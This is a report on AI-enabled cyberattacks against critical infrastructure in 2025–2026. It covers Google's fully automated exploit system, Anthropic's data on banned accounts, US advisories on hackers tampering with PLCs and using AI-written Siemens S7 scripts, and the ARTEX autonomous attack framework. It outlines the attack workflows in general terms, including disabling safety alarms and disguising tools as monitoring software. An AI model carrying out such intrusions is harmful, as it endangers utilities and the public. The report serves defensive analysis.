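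In November 2026, Google reported an attack system that ran without a person at any stage of the intrusion. The system monitors widely used software for security updates and compares the code before and after each one to identify the flaw it fixes. It then writes an exploit and uses it on organisations that have not yet installed the update. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that data on the hackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

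Anthropic and Google each describe their case as a first, but for different reasons. The hackers in Anthropic's 2025 case left most of the work to AI but still gave the approvals themselves, while those in Google's case removed human approval too. Only Anthropic's case has a firm state attribution. Google's attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code, and the company names neither a group nor a state. A state preparing for war might also avoid such a system because, as Otto notes, these tools give up stealth for speed and leave many traces. A utility that is slow to install updates would be exposed either way, since the system could find it without specifically looking for water or electricity companies.

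Google also reported activity more closely connected to states and strategic industries. In one case, attackers used publicly available attack frameworks against an American aerospace organisation. In another, a China-linked group was building its own framework, probably for espionage. By then defenders were also dealing with ARTEX.

### What 832 banned accounts add

Individual cases cannot show how common this behaviour is. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, covering the year to March 2026, is broader, but it includes only Claude accounts about which the company had enough detail.

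Most of the hackers were still preparing attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malware or do similar preparatory work. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network. Lateral movement is especially relevant to infrastructure because an intruder who enters through a utility's office computers usually has to move through the network to reach the operational technology (OT).

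The use of AI was shifting towards the later stages of an intrusion. AI-assisted searches for accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9% between the two halves of the year, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

The rise in risk is harder to interpret. Anthropic's score combines the hacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact, so hackers can score fairly high without having attacked anyone. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also anonymised the accounts, so readers cannot tell from the figures whether state-linked groups followed the same trend.

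### Does skill still reveal a state?

These figures give some support to Anthropic's claim that skill is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind an attack. The least skilled hackers used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between a hacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. A long list of techniques no longer indicates an expert, but this finding is narrower than Anthropic's claim because the study does not compare states with criminals.

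The Changsha group is better evidence. Two undergraduates helped run its programme, which searched for unknown flaws around the clock. A few years ago, such a programme would have suggested a well-funded state laboratory. The students were not typical amateurs, though, as one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

Investigators have never relied on skill alone to identify attackers. Anthropic connected GTG-20006 with Russia through its methods and targets, and an ordinary thief would have little use for Ukrainian officials' private messages or a drone's vision system. But AI may also obscure other clues. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a Chinese espionage group that has used AI to expand its collection of malware, which the security company Bitdefender sorts into seven families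 of remote-access tools. Investigators often link attacks by their shared behaviour and tools, and Uren expects this to become much harder if other groups also use AI this way.

Targets are also a less dependable clue when the victim is a utility, because criminals attack utilities too. In one case in Anthropic's September report, intruders at an energy company claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic does not report that they proved it. An investigator who knew only the target and the claim might well have suspected a state, but Anthropic links the intruders to ShinyHunters, an extortion group seeking money.

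## Have AI-written tools reached the controllers that run physical equipment?

AI-written tools have probably reached these controllers. In August 2026, five US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States, but the agencies did not report any damage. An Iranian-affiliated group disrupted American PLCs in spring 2026, but the official account of its attacks does not mention AI.

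### Disruption without any known AI

That account is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), advisory AA26-097A. The FBI, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and four other US bodies published it in April and updated it in July. They assess that the group has disrupted PLCs since at least March, in sectors including water, energy and local government. They also assess that the attacks escalated, probably because of hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel. They compare the campaign with the 2023 attacks by CyberAv3ngers but do not say the same people are responsible.

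The hackers looked for programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that their owners had left open to the internet without proper protection. They connected from rented servers, using the same manufacturers' programming software that plant engineers use. They copied the PLCs' project files, which hold their programs and settings. They then changed or deleted parts of the programs and altered the readings on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without the operators being warned. At one site the hackers left the normal program in place but added instructions that overrode the ones responsible for safe operation.

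Some victims lost money and had their operations disrupted. The agencies do not name them or report any injuries. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* reports attacks on operational technology (OT) in at least 12 states, with no confirmed interruption of a water supply.

The hackers may still have used AI. Investigators worked with victims and published 21 internet addresses, some of which the group had used since January 2025, but such evidence would rarely show what someone had asked a chatbot. CyberAv3ngers had already asked ChatGPT about industrial devices by 2024. In this campaign, though, the manufacturers' software did much of the technical work, since it can connect to a PLC, display its program and load a new one. Working out which instructions kept the plant safe was probably harder. An LLM might help by explaining an unfamiliar program,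 but the agencies do not report that this group used one.

### Scripts for Siemens controllers

The August warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), is the first official account in this history to put AI-written code and industrial controllers together. The NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency wrote it. In general terms, the hackers they describe work like this:

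1. They use public services that scan the internet to find Siemens S7 controllers with outdated software or poor protection.
2. They gather published information about those models and their known flaws.
3. They use AI to write scripts around a free, open-source library that handles communication with Siemens controllers.
4. They test the scripts and use AI to revise them quickly.
5. They disguise the resulting tools as monitoring software.

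The disguise makes sense because real monitoring software also connects to PLCs and collects readings. A security team that sees such a connection may assume it is routine work, particularly if an outside contractor maintains the plant.

The tools can read from and write to a controller's memory, settings and program. Reading lets hackers learn what the controller does. For example, a number in its memory that rises whenever a tank fills is probably the water level. Writing lets them change what the equipment does, for instance so that the tank overflows or runs dry. The targets also include Siemens safety controllers, which bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. Tampering with one could remove the protection against damage that the hackers cause elsewhere.

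It is not entirely clear how far the hackers have gone. The agencies list both reading and writing among the hackers' current activities, and mention data blocks, where a PLC stores the values its program uses. But they also assess that the hackers are using read access to prepare for "future write operations". Perhaps the hackers have made small test changes without trying to disrupt anything. The agencies do not say how many controllers the hackers accessed, or whether all the writing took place at working sites.

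The most targeted sectors are critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies think the activity is "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance" to develop the hackers' abilities and prepare for later disruption. That resembles Volt Typhoon's pre-positioning, but Volt Typhoon usually starts in an office network, while these hackers directly target controllers reachable from the internet.

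### How much did AI help?

The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working scripts and malicious tools for industrial systems. They don't quantify the reduction or compare it with the work of hackers who don't use AI.

The agencies also do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. Investigators might have found the hackers' chatbot logs on a server, or an AI company might have matched the code to an account. Either would be good evidence, whereas the style of the code, such as unusually thorough comments, would be weaker evidence. The agencies call the work "AI-generated" in some places and "AI-assisted" in others, and the second term could cover a skilled programmer who had a model tidy up a script. The NSA may well have evidence it cannot publish, in which case outsiders have to take the claim on trust.

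The claim is plausible for hackers who cannot program. An LLM can help them with the programming language, the library and the way the controller organises its memory, all of which they would otherwise have to learn. But the library already handles much of the difficult communication, and the Iranian-affiliated group managed with the manufacturers' software and no known AI. Compared with that group, the gain in skill looks modest. The gain in time could be larger, because a script can try many controllers in the time a person takes to work through one.

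Hackers with a working script also need to know which change would cause serious damage at a particular plant. The agencies do not report that AI gave the hackers this knowledge. They describe the hackers as still studying their targets, which suggests that learning this takes time even with AI.

SecurityWeek repeats the agencies' claim and notes that they mention no high-impact attacks. Its article quotes no outside industrial-security specialist, so it adds little independent support for the claim.

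### Is Iran behind the scripts?

Commentators have inferred a link to Iran, but the agencies do not make one. SecurityWeek calls the hackers unidentified but notes that the warning followed a series of Iran-linked attacks on American water systems. There is some reason to suspect a connection, because the July update to AA26-097A, issued only weeks before the Siemens warning, added a Siemens S7 model to the Iranian-affiliated group's known targets. Both advisories also mention water and energy.

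The overlap is weak evidence, though, because many industries use Siemens controllers. The methods also differ, since the Iranian-affiliated group used the manufacturers' software and the hackers in the August advisory build their own tools. All five agencies that wrote the August advisory had just publicly named Iran in the earlier one and could have named it again, so they were probably either not confident enough or unwilling to reveal how they knew. They may also be describing more than one group.

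### Why the defences are familiar

The scripts rely on exposed devices, known flaws and weak or missing passwords, so the agencies recommend much the same measures as they would against scripts written by hand. They advise owners to list their controllers, install security updates, set passwords, watch for unusual connections, and take the controllers off the public internet so that scripts can't reach them from there.

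AA26-097A advises owners of PLCs with a physical mode switch to leave the switch in the "run" position, which prevents remote changes. They need to check the controller's program first, because the switch would otherwise lock in any changes hackers had already made.

Some owners do not know that their PLCs are exposed, because a contractor set up the remote connection. Security updates may have to wait until a plant can stop the equipment, and the agencies want owners to test them first. If AI helps hackers adapt as quickly as the agencies believe, these delays become more dangerous, even though the weaknesses are old.

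### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

The warnings that followed in the autumn were about a different kind of tool, ARTEX. It is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps, often against several targets at once. In the copies that attackers controlled, the agents most often used a cheap external model from DeepSeek.

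The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, dates malicious use of the tool to at least August, a month after its release. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The FBI warns that people with little technical skill can use ARTEX to run complex attacks on many organisations. Criminals used it to steal from financial institutions in South Korea the personal information of some 67,000 people.

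The FBI lists energy and telecommunications among the targeted sectors, but the intrusions it describes took place in office IT and cloud systems. The AI agents exploited flaws in websites, tested stolen cloud passwords and searched the servers that manage employees' logins. Security software blocked some attempts to move on to those servers, according to the FBI. These intrusions could help hackers reach physical equipment if a utility connects its office network to the one that runs the equipment, but breaking into an energy company's website does not give them control of its power lines.

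Several companies connect ARTEX with China. The FBI's summary mentions only "a variety of malicious cyber actors", while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that these actors include criminals and states. Microsoft attributes one of the best-known attacks, on the software company ConnectWise, to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked Vapor Panda, a group based in China, to another campaign, which targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them.

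In the ConnectWise attack, the hackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts, and Microsoft found that they entered some customers' systems. The FBI's alert says the attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers' accounts. But Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprinted the alert six days later, refers to attempted sign-ins, which matches Microsoft's account.

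ARTEX became harder to control after its developer withdrew the code in October. The Hacker News reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were exposed to the internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Security researchers run some of these panels, so this is not a count of attackers. Hackers can also get others to pay for the AI. Greig reports that Amazon found China-linked groups using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then using those keys to power the search for more.

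### What the agencies reported

On 30 November, CISA confirmed that AI agents had been involved in attacks on American infrastructure organisations. CISA reports in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The report names ARTEX and four similar tools but does not mention controllers. CISA found that the tools make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change the hackers' techniques or the flaws they target.

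The scale of the "numerous" attacks is unclear. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected, and The Hacker News notes that CISA does not separate attempts from successful intrusions.

The FBI issued its next warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), on 5 December. The bureau uses "super intelligence" to refer to the AI in these tools, not to AI that exceeds human intelligence. It reports campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, "including government and law enforcement", so not all the targets were utilities. The technical traces in the warning come from login systems, cloud accounts and web interfaces, and the FBI does not blame a particular state for the campaigns.

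The FBI calls the attacks "largely automated", but The Hacker News reports that people chose the targets and oversaw the agents in the campaigns documented so far. People played a similar role in the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a 24 November post. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen the increase since September, and that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. None of the weaknesses was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The tools were also noisy on a network, which helps defenders, but the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto,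 2026) reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

*What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had not linked the tool to any of several autumn outages that looked like attacks on infrastructure. In mid-November, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for hours, and major banks had technical problems. The FBI issued its first ARTEX alert the same week as the flight stoppage.

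Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no public report of ARTEX or a similar tool reaching an industrial controller. The most recent article, Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026), covers a warning the FBI issued the day before. In *Cyber chief*, however, the NCSC forecasts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.
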